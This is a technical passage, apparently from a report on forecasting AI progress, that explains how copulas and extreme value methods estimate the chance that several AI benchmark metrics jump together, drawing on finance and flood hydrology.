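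Li therefore recommends comparing copulas at the same rank correlation, which doesn't depend on either metric's own distribution. One such measure, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs of years in which the two metrics changed in the same direction minus the share in which they changed in opposite directions. A normal copula with a correlation of 0.7 has a tau of 0.49, as does a Student t copula with the same correlation parameter. The t copula comes from the Student t distribution, which resembles the normal but produces extreme values more often. The lower a parameter called the degrees of freedom, the more often these extremes occur.

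### The tail dependence coefficient

The upper tail dependence coefficient is the chance that one metric exceeds a high percentile, given that another exceeds the same percentile of its own distribution, in the limit as that percentile approaches 100%:

λ = lim P(F₂(X₂) > u | F₁(X₁) > u) as u → 1.

*Tail dependence for copulas* (2018) gives the matching coefficient for the lower tail, which is the limit of C(u, u)/u as u approaches zero.

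For a normal copula, λ is zero unless the correlation is exactly 1. To see why, suppose the correlation is 0.7 and one metric is x standard deviations above trend. The other is then 0.7x above trend on average, with a standard deviation of 0.71. Its average shortfall, 0.3x, grows with x, but its standard deviation stays the same. The shortfall is about one of those standard deviations for a 1-in-100 surprise, 1.3 for a 1-in-1,000 surprise and 2.0 for a one-in-a-million surprise. With a correlation of 0.95, the shortfall grows more slowly, but the chance that the other metric also reaches x still goes to zero as x increases.

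With a t copula, the spread grows along with the gap, so their ratio levels off and λ is positive. For correlation ρ and ν degrees of freedom,

λ = 2 · t_(ν+1)( −√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)) ),

where t_(ν+1) is the cumulative distribution of a Student t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. When ρ is 0.7 and ν is 4, the square root is √(5 × 0.3/1.7), or 0.94. The chance of a value below −0.94 is 0.195, so λ is 0.39.

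The growing spread comes from a random multiplier that all the metrics share under the t distribution. A forecaster can simulate the distribution by drawing correlated normal surprises for a year and multiplying them all by this number. With four degrees of freedom, the multiplier is above 2 in about 9% of years and above 3 in about 2%. An extreme surprise in one metric therefore suggests that the year's multiplier is large, which makes extreme surprises in the other metrics more likely.

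The next table gives the chance that two metrics both have a surprise of a given rarity in the same year. Both copulas have a correlation of 0.7, and the t copula has four degrees of freedom.

| Chance of each surprise | Independent | Normal copula | t copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 51 | 1 in 42 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 375 | 1 in 235 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 6,300 | 1 in 2,500 |

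The two copulas give similar results for 1-in-20 surprises. If one metric has such a surprise, the chance that the other does too is 39% under the normal copula and 48% under the t copula. The chances are 16% and 40% for 1-in-1,000 surprises, and 4% and 39% for one-in-a-million surprises. Both copulas make joint extremes far more likely than independence does, so a tail-dependence coefficient of zero doesn't justify multiplying the separate chances.

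Data on ordinary jumps isn't enough to tell which copula is right. When one metric has a 1-in-20 surprise, the chance that the other does too is 39% under both a normal copula with a correlation of 0.7 and a t copula with a correlation of 0.58. For 1-in-1,000 surprises, the same t copula gives 31%, about twice the normal figure. Waiting for rarer surprises doesn't help much, because with quarterly data two 1-in-100 surprises would coincide about once in 94 years under the table's normal copula and once in 59 years under its t copula.

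The t copula also makes questionable assumptions. Its degrees of freedom are hard to know, and raising them from 4 to 10 halves the tail dependence coefficient λ to 0.19. The shared multiplier also creates tail dependence between uncorrelated metrics, with a λ of 0.08 at four degrees of freedom.

A weak overall correlation can also hide strong dependence in the tail. Li describes a mixture in which two quantities share the same percentile in some fraction of cases and are independent in the rest. If that fraction is 10%, their rank correlation and their tail dependence coefficient, λ, are both 0.1. A normal copula has a λ of zero even with a correlation of 0.95. A rare event that moves every metric equally would have the same effect as the mixture.

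### When jumps coincide but setbacks don't

The normal and t copulas treat both directions alike, so they make joint setbacks (surprises far below trend) exactly as likely as joint jumps. The Gumbel copula has dependence in the upper tail only:

C(u, v) = exp(−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ)), with λ = 2 − 2^(1/θ) in the upper tail.

The Clayton copula has it in the lower tail only:

C(u, v) = (u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ), with λ = 2^(−1/θ) in the lower tail.

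In both formulas, a higher θ means stronger dependence. The next table sets θ so that all four copulas have a tau of 0.49.

| Copula | Two 1-in-1,000 jumps | Two 1-in-1,000 setbacks | Upper λ | Lower λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 in 6,300 | 1 in 6,300 | 0 | 0 |
| t, four degrees of freedom | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,500 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Gumbel | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 18,000 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Clayton | 1 in 340,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 0 | 0.70 |

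Joint jumps are about 200 times as likely with the Gumbel copula as with the Clayton, although the overall strength of dependence is the same.

One reason to expect the Gumbel pattern in AI is that a good surprise at one company can raise several frontier scores, while rivals' results limit the effect of a bad surprise.

A frontier score is the highest among many models' scores. *The t Copula and Related Copulas* (Demarta and McNeil, 2005) derives the copula that the highest values approach when the underlying quantities follow a joint t distribution, and shows that the Gumbel copula is a good practical approximation to it. Applying this result to frontier scores assumes a large number of independent models, but the frontier consists of a few related ones. If the models' scores had a normal copula instead, the highest scores on different metrics would become independent as the number of models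 grew.

The Clayton pattern is more plausible when capital or chips run short. A shortage holds back almost every developer, but the advances made during it may be cheap, specialised improvements that each help one domain. The same metrics could therefore follow the Gumbel pattern while investment is growing and the Clayton pattern in a funding crisis.

The copula explains only part of the asymmetry. A record score can't fall, so even a year without progress puts a benchmark only 12 months behind trend, but there is no such limit on how far ahead it can get. The limit on falling behind belongs in each metric's own distribution. The copula determines how often several metrics stall in the same year.

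### The warning from finance

Li's paper is best known for its supposed part in the financial crisis of 2007–8. *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2013) traces its central idea to life insurance. Actuaries had used copulas to model "broken heart" syndrome, in which the death of one spouse raises the other's risk of dying, and found that accounting for it cut the value of a joint annuity by about 5%. Li treated a company's default like a death and linked companies' survival times with a copula. Li also showed that CreditMetrics, J.P. Morgan's system for measuring credit risk, already used a normal copula, though not under that name.

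Banks used copula models to value collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which divide the income from a pool of loans or bonds into layers called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs the first losses. The safest tranche loses money only if many borrowers default together, so its value depends on the joint tail.

Salmon's *Wired* article *Recipe for Disaster* (2009) blamed Li's formula for much of the financial crisis and said that people had largely ignored warnings about its limits. MacKenzie and Spears' companion article, *‘A device for being able to book P&L’* (2013), draws on 114 interviews and reaches a different conclusion. Of the eight modellers they interviewed before the crisis, five gave an opinion of the normal copula, and four of those opinions were negative. The fifth modeller, who was experimenting with a t copula, came closest to defending the normal copula but acknowledged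 that it lacked fat tails.

Modellers could see a flaw in the normal copula model every day. It assumes a single correlation for a pool of loans, but to match market prices they always had to use a higher one for the safest tranche than for the middle ones. This might mean that investors expected more joint defaults than the model allows. One interviewee's more mundane explanation was that nobody would read the prospectus and hire a lawyer for an extra return of 0.03% on the safest tranche.

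Banks kept the model because everyone else used it. Accountants and risk controllers checked trades against it, and traders needed a standard valuation to count a ten-year deal's expected profit towards this year's bonus. A modeller with a better method could have lost money for years while the rest of the market priced with the old one.

These banks' trading desks lost money on CDOs backed by company debt, but not enough to threaten the financial system. The worst losses came from CDOs backed by mortgage securities, on which Citigroup lost $34 billion and the insurer AIG $33 billion. Credit rating agencies had assessed these CDOs with normal copula models, mostly older, single-period models that drew little on Li's work. In 2001, Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.3 between securities backed by similar mortgages, the same figure it used for companies in one industry. The agencies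 based their default probabilities on years when house prices had risen almost continuously.

Some CDO creators then ran optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding pools that would still earn top ratings, so the models' errors influenced which pools they built. MacKenzie and Spears conclude that neither Li nor the normal copula by itself caused the crisis. A t copula with the same correlation would have predicted more joint defaults, but it would have used the same default probabilities. A forecaster who estimates the chance of an AI jump from a few quiet years makes a similar mistake, whichever copula joins the metrics.

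### Copulas and AI data

A brief literature search found no published work that fits a copula to surprises in AI progress metrics. The closest proposal, *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025), suggests choosing a distribution for each event in a risk scenario and joining the distributions with a normal, t, Clayton or Gumbel copula. It concerns quantities such as cost and time to completion rather than benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues link benchmarks through a single capability number instead of a copula.

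Other researchers have fitted copulas to language models' answers. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) uses Gumbel copulas to model the dependence between two models' confidence in their answers, and these closely matched the data for Meta's Llama models. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses the normal copula for the link between refusing a question and getting it wrong when forced to answer, because on average it fitted better than the t, Gumbel and Clayton copulas. *CopRoute* (2026) uses several copulas to route questions between language models and gets similar results with the normal and t copulas on most benchmarks.

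A forecaster can't use these results to choose a copula for jumps, because they describe how answers vary from question to question at one time, while a broad jump depends on how metrics depart from trend over the years. A copula can also fit well overall and still be wrong in the tail, because most of the data lie outside it.

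## Extreme value methods and the heavy-tailed common factor

A copula fitted to all the data mostly describes ordinary periods. Multivariate extreme value methods instead model only the largest observations, to test whether they occur together. Hydrologists use them for floods and financial researchers for market crashes, usually with decades of data.

### Extremes that coincide and extremes that separate

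The tail dependence coefficient, χ (chi), is the probability that one variable is extreme given that another is, in the limit as the extremes become rarer. A χ above zero means that even the rarest extremes sometimes occur together, while a χ of zero means that the chance of this shrinks to nothing.

Classical theory treats a χ of zero as plain independence, which Kiriliouk, Segers and Warchoł (2014), in *Nonparametric estimation of extremal dependence*, call inadequate, because it would make every pair of imperfectly correlated normal variables independent. A second measure, χ̄ (chi-bar), shows how quickly the extremes separate. It is the limit, as the percentile u approaches 100%, of

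χ̄(u) = 2 ln P(one exceeds u) / ln P(both exceed u) − 1.

χ̄ is 0 for independent metrics, equals the correlation for a normal copula, and is 1 when extremes coincide in the limit. If a surprise in each of two metrics becomes ten times rarer, surprises in both at once become about 10 times rarer when χ̄ is 1, 15 times rarer when it is 0.7, and 100 times rarer when it is 0.

Both measures are limits, and values in real data can be far from them. For 1-in-1,000 surprises, χ̄(u) is 0.58 under a normal copula with a correlation of 0.7, where the limit is 0.7, and 0.77 under the matching t copula with four degrees of freedom, where the limit is 1.

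Kiriliouk and colleagues apply these ideas to 14 years of weekly returns (729 weeks) for JP Morgan, Citibank and IBM. They put the losses on a common scale. For each pair of stocks, they keep the 5% of weeks with the largest combined loss, about 36 weeks, and calculate each stock's share of that loss. For the two banks, the shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which suggests that their worst weeks coincide. For JP Morgan and IBM, the shares cluster near 0 and 1, so one stock usually fell much harder than the other.

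### The conditional model

Heffernan and Tawn (2004), in *A conditional approach for multivariate extreme values*, developed a method for modeling how other metrics behave when one is extreme. It works whether or not the extremes occur together.

The first step is to fit each metric's own distribution, using a special curve for the tail above a high threshold and the observed data below it. The second is to convert every metric to a common scale on which a 1-in-100 surprise is 4.6 and a 1-in-1,000 surprise is 6.9. The third is to keep only the periods in which metric 1 is above a high threshold and fit

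Y₂ = a·Y₁ + Y₁^b · R,

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the two surprises on the common scale and R is a residual that doesn't depend on Y₁. This is the version for positively related metrics. If a = 1 and b = 0, the extremes coincide in the limit, and otherwise they separate. A normal copula with a correlation of 0.7 gives a = 0.49 and b = 0.5.

With those values and a residual of 1, a 1-in-100 surprise in metric 1 comes with a 1-in-80 surprise in metric 2. A 1-in-1,000 surprise in metric 1 comes with only a 1-in-400 surprise in metric 2, so metric 2 falls further behind. With a = 1, b = 0 and a residual of −0.2, the same two surprises in metric 1 come with surprises of 1 in 80 and 1 in 800 in metric 2.

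To estimate a joint probability, the forecaster simulates extreme values of metric 1, adds a randomly chosen past residual to each, converts the results back to the original units and counts how often the other metrics are extreme too. The forecaster must repeat this with each metric in turn as the starting point. Heffernan and Tawn also recommend checking that the results are stable across thresholds, and they resample the data to measure uncertainty.

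The method has been applied to air pollution in Leeds, with winter and summer treated separately. High ozone and high nitrogen dioxide tend to occur together in summer, when sunlight drives the reactions that link them, but not in winter. Dependence between AI metrics could change in a similar way when a new training method spreads, and a model fitted to all periods together would miss the change.

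### How much data floods require

*Model-based inference of conditional extreme value distributions with hydrological applications* (Towe, Tawn and colleagues, 2018) uses daily flows from 46 river gauges in north-west England, with about 30 years of data per gauge. For a group of ten gauges, it estimates the chance that at least five others exceed their 100-year level when one particular gauge does. The original method gave 4.3%, with a 95% interval from 0 to 12.2%, so roughly 11,000 days of data per gauge were too few to distinguish a chance near zero from one in eight.

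The estimate can also depend on which gauge the calculation starts from. Towe and colleagues calculated the chance of flows at least as high across the region as those of Storm Desmond in December 2015. The original method gave about 1 in a billion when it started from a gauge near Lancaster, and less than 1 in 600 billion when it started from one in Cumbria. Their version, which joins the residuals with a normal copula, gave 8 in a billion from the Lancaster gauge and 4 in a billion from the Cumbrian one. *Flood risk estimation via geometric extremal graphical models* (2026) describes a newer method that avoids fitting a separate model for each gauge.

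Towe and colleagues also tested the methods on artificial data for which the true probabilities were known. Each dataset had 5,000 observations of five variables, with 100 observations in the tail. The methods first had to estimate a and b, the two numbers that describe how dependence changes in the tail. They then put the chance of all five variables reaching 1-in-1,000 extremes at once at a third to a half of its true value, and none of the 95% intervals contained that value. The estimates were close when the correct a and b were supplied, so most of the error came from estimating those two numbers.

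In *Why extreme floods are more common than you might think*, Towe, Tawn and Lamb use data from 916 gauges in England and Wales to estimate a 78% chance that at least one gauge exceeds its 100-year level in a given year. The chance would be 1% if all the gauges always flooded together and almost 100% if they were independent. When at least one gauge exceeds its 10-year level, an average of 11 do, but at the 10,000-year level the average is only three. The most extreme floods are more local, so a forecaster who extrapolated from ordinary floods would overestimate how widespread they are.

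### When one large shock moves everything

AI surprises could follow the opposite pattern, with the largest ones being the broadest. Whether they do depends on which part of a surprise has the heavier tail. Suppose the surprise in metric i is

xᵢ = b·Z + s·eᵢ,

where Z is a shared shock, eᵢ is the metric's own noise, and b and s set their sizes (b is no longer the exponent from the conditional model). The shock and the noises are independent, and all have power-law tails with exponent α. This means that the chance of exceeding a large value x is about c·x^(−α), for some constant c. With α = 3, doubling x makes a surprise eight times rarer. Under a normal distribution, going from three to six standard deviations makes it more than a million times rarer.

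When a sum of power-law quantities is very large, it is almost always because one of them is very large. The chance that one metric exceeds x is therefore about

c·b^α·x^(−α) + c·s^α·x^(−α),

where the first term comes from the shared shock and the second from the metric's own noise. Two metrics can both exceed x because of a single large shared shock, which has a probability of about c·b^α·x^(−α). They could also do so because two separate noises are large at once, but that probability shrinks like x^(−2α) and soon becomes negligible. Dividing the chance that both exceed x by the chance that one does gives

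χ = b^α / (b^α + s^α).

With a correlation of 0.7 and a total variance of 1, b² is 0.7 and s² is 0.3. For α = 3, b³ is 0.586 and s³ is 0.164, so χ is 0.78. With a correlation of 0.3, χ would be 0.22. The same reasoning applies to ten metrics with equal loadings, because a shared shock large enough to push one past an extreme threshold pushes them all past it. So at a correlation of 0.7, if one metric had an extreme surprise, the other nine would all have one too 78% of the time.

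Malevergne and Sornette (2002) derive this formula for a stock and the market in *Tail Dependence of Factor Models*. In *Hedging Extreme Co-Movements*, they show that if two stocks share only the market factor, their χ with each other is the smaller of their χ values with the market. If coding had a χ of 0.78 with the shared shock and robotics had 0.22, their χ with each other would be 0.22. The metric least connected to the shared shock therefore limits how broad an extreme jump can be.

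χ is 1 if the shared shock has a heavier tail than the noise, and 0 if the noise has the heavier tail. A normal shared shock also gives a χ of 0, whatever the noise. The next table compares four cases, all with a correlation of 0.7. "Heavy" means a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a tail exponent of 3. Each percentage is the chance that a second metric has a surprise at least as rare as the first one's.

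| Shared shock | Own noise | 1-in-10 surprise | 1-in-100 | 1-in-1,000 | Limit (χ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Normal | 46% | 62% | 82% | 100% |
| Heavy | Heavy | 52% | 54% | 66% | 78% |
| Normal | Normal | 47% | 27% | 16% | 0% |
| Normal | Heavy | 53% | 21% | 0.8% | 0% |

The figures for the four cases are within seven percentage points of one another for 1-in-10 surprises, but range from less than 1% to 82% for 1-in-1,000 surprises. The highest and lowest cases also swap places, so ordinary surprises are a poor guide to which case makes joint extremes most likely.

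As α rises, the t distribution approaches the normal, for which χ is 0, yet the formula gives a χ close to 1 whenever b is larger than s. Malevergne and Sornette explain that the result depends on whether α or the size of the surprise is taken to infinity first. When α is high, the power law holds only for surprises too rare to matter in practice, so a forecaster should calculate the probability at the threshold of interest instead of relying on χ.

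### Where the largest AI surprises come from

For AI, the question is whether the largest surprises come from general methods, which act as shocks shared across metrics, or from targeted training and flawed tests, which act as noise specific to individual metrics. Both have produced large surprises.

Reasoning models are the best candidate for a large shared shock, although the metrics that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming. Other score differences seem to reflect narrower changes. Minerva's jump on MATH followed further training on mathematical text, and the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores came from the harness alone.

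A forecaster can check this by listing the largest surprises in each metric and counting how many other distinct metrics were also far above trend in the same quarter. If the count rises with the size of the surprise, the shared shock probably has the heavier tail. If the count falls, larger AI surprises are less widespread, as with floods.

Test flaws can distort this check. If a few changes to the test harness produce the largest surprises, each metric's own noise appears to have a heavy tail and χ looks low. Removing those surprises might show that the largest genuine gains were broad. But the forecaster needs a removal rule that doesn't depend on the result, such as counting only scores from one standard harness.

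The scale also matters. Raw scores can't exceed 100%, so their surprises can't follow a power law indefinitely, while surprises measured in log-odds or months of progress have no such cap. Rescaling a metric without changing the order of its surprises doesn't change χ, but a shared shock and noise that add together on one scale may not do so on another.

### Estimates from 30, 100 and 1,000 observations

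A simulation shows how imprecise direct estimates are. Each run draws pairs of surprises, counts the top tenth in metric A as extreme, and records the share of these in which metric B is extreme too. If the true chance is 50% and the pairs are independent of each other, the binomial formula gives the spread of that share across runs.

| Observations | Extremes in metric A | Range containing at least 95% of estimates |
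|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 0% to 100% |
| 100 | 10 | 20% to 80% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 40% to 60% |

With 30 observations, a quarter of simulations produce either no coincidences or only coincidences. Even 1,000 observations aren't enough to distinguish the four cases in the previous table, because their true values for 1-in-10 surprises are all between 46% and 53%.

A higher threshold better distinguishes a heavy-tailed shared shock from heavy-tailed noise, but it leaves fewer extremes to count. Among 1,000 observations of one metric, about ten are 1-in-100 surprises. On average, the second metric would also be extreme in six of those ten if only the shared shock had a heavy tail, and in two if only the noise did. A forecaster who attributed four or more joint extremes to the shared shock, and fewer to the noise, would be wrong 4% of the time when the shared shock had the heavy tail and 14% of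 the time when the noise did. However, collecting 1,000 quarterly observations would take 250 years.

Counting every model as an observation would give the forecaster dozens a year, but these observations are not independent, because models released in the same months share chips, published methods and often a developer. Suppose 100 models come out over ten quarters, ten in each, and the surprises of models in the same quarter have a correlation of 0.5. The average surprise is then only as reliable as that of about 18 independent models. For extremes the problem can be worse, because one large shared shock could make all ten models in a quarter exceed the threshold on both metrics, and the forecaster would count one event as ten.

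Hydrologists face the same problem when a flood lasts for days or moves downstream, and the national study counted high flows within the same week as one event. For data with short-range dependence, Ribatet's documentation for statistical software suggests resampling whole blocks of consecutive observations, each much longer than the dependence lasts and much shorter than the full record. If a new training method affects releases for a year, six years of AI data contain at most six blocks, which is too few to learn much about extremes.

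### Partial remedies

Malevergne and Sornette consider direct estimation of χ essentially impossible, because the number of usable observations goes to zero as the threshold rises. They instead estimate the factor model's parameters, which uses much more of the data, and calculate χ from those. For 12 large US stocks from 1991 to 2000, each stock's χ with the market was between 0.03 and 0.17. In their first paper, estimates of this kind agreed well with how stocks behaved during the ten largest market losses from 1962 to 2000. The exception was a bias that suggested the October 1987 crash was an outlier, so a model fitted to the other events can miss the broadest one.

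The method also assumes that a forecaster can tell whether the shared shock or the noise has the heavier tail. With ten observations in the tail, the usual estimate of an exponent of 3 has a standard error of about 0.95, which is too large to distinguish 3 from 3.5. Yet χ is 1 if the shared shock has an exponent of 3 and the noise has an exponent of 3.5, and 0 if the exponents are swapped.

Pooling data from many technologies, as Farmer and Lafond did with costs, gives a forecaster more surprises to study. If the technologies all follow the same kind of random process, the pooled data can help estimate how heavy a single metric's tail is. To learn about joint extremes, the forecaster also has to assume that pairs of other technologies depend on one another in the same way AI metrics do. That is doubtful, because one AI model can move many benchmarks on the same day. Farmer and Lafond also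 assumed normal noise for convenience, which rules out heavy tails.

A Bayesian forecaster can add a prior, which is a starting judgement about the chance that extremes coincide. Suppose one forecaster's prior averages 50% and another's averages 25%, each with the weight of four observations. After seeing two coincidences in three extremes, they would estimate 57% and 43%. After 60 in 100, they would almost agree, at 60% and 59%. AI provides so little data that much of the estimate comes from the prior, so the forecaster should publish the prior with the result.

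The last option is to report a range. If two metrics each have a 1-in-1,000 surprise, the chance that both happen in the same year ranges from about 1 in 125,000 to about 1 in 1,200 across the four cases. This range assumes that the correlation is 0.7 and that one of the four cases is roughly right. It could be wider if the correlation is uncertain, and narrower if a study of the largest past surprises ruled out the case at either end.
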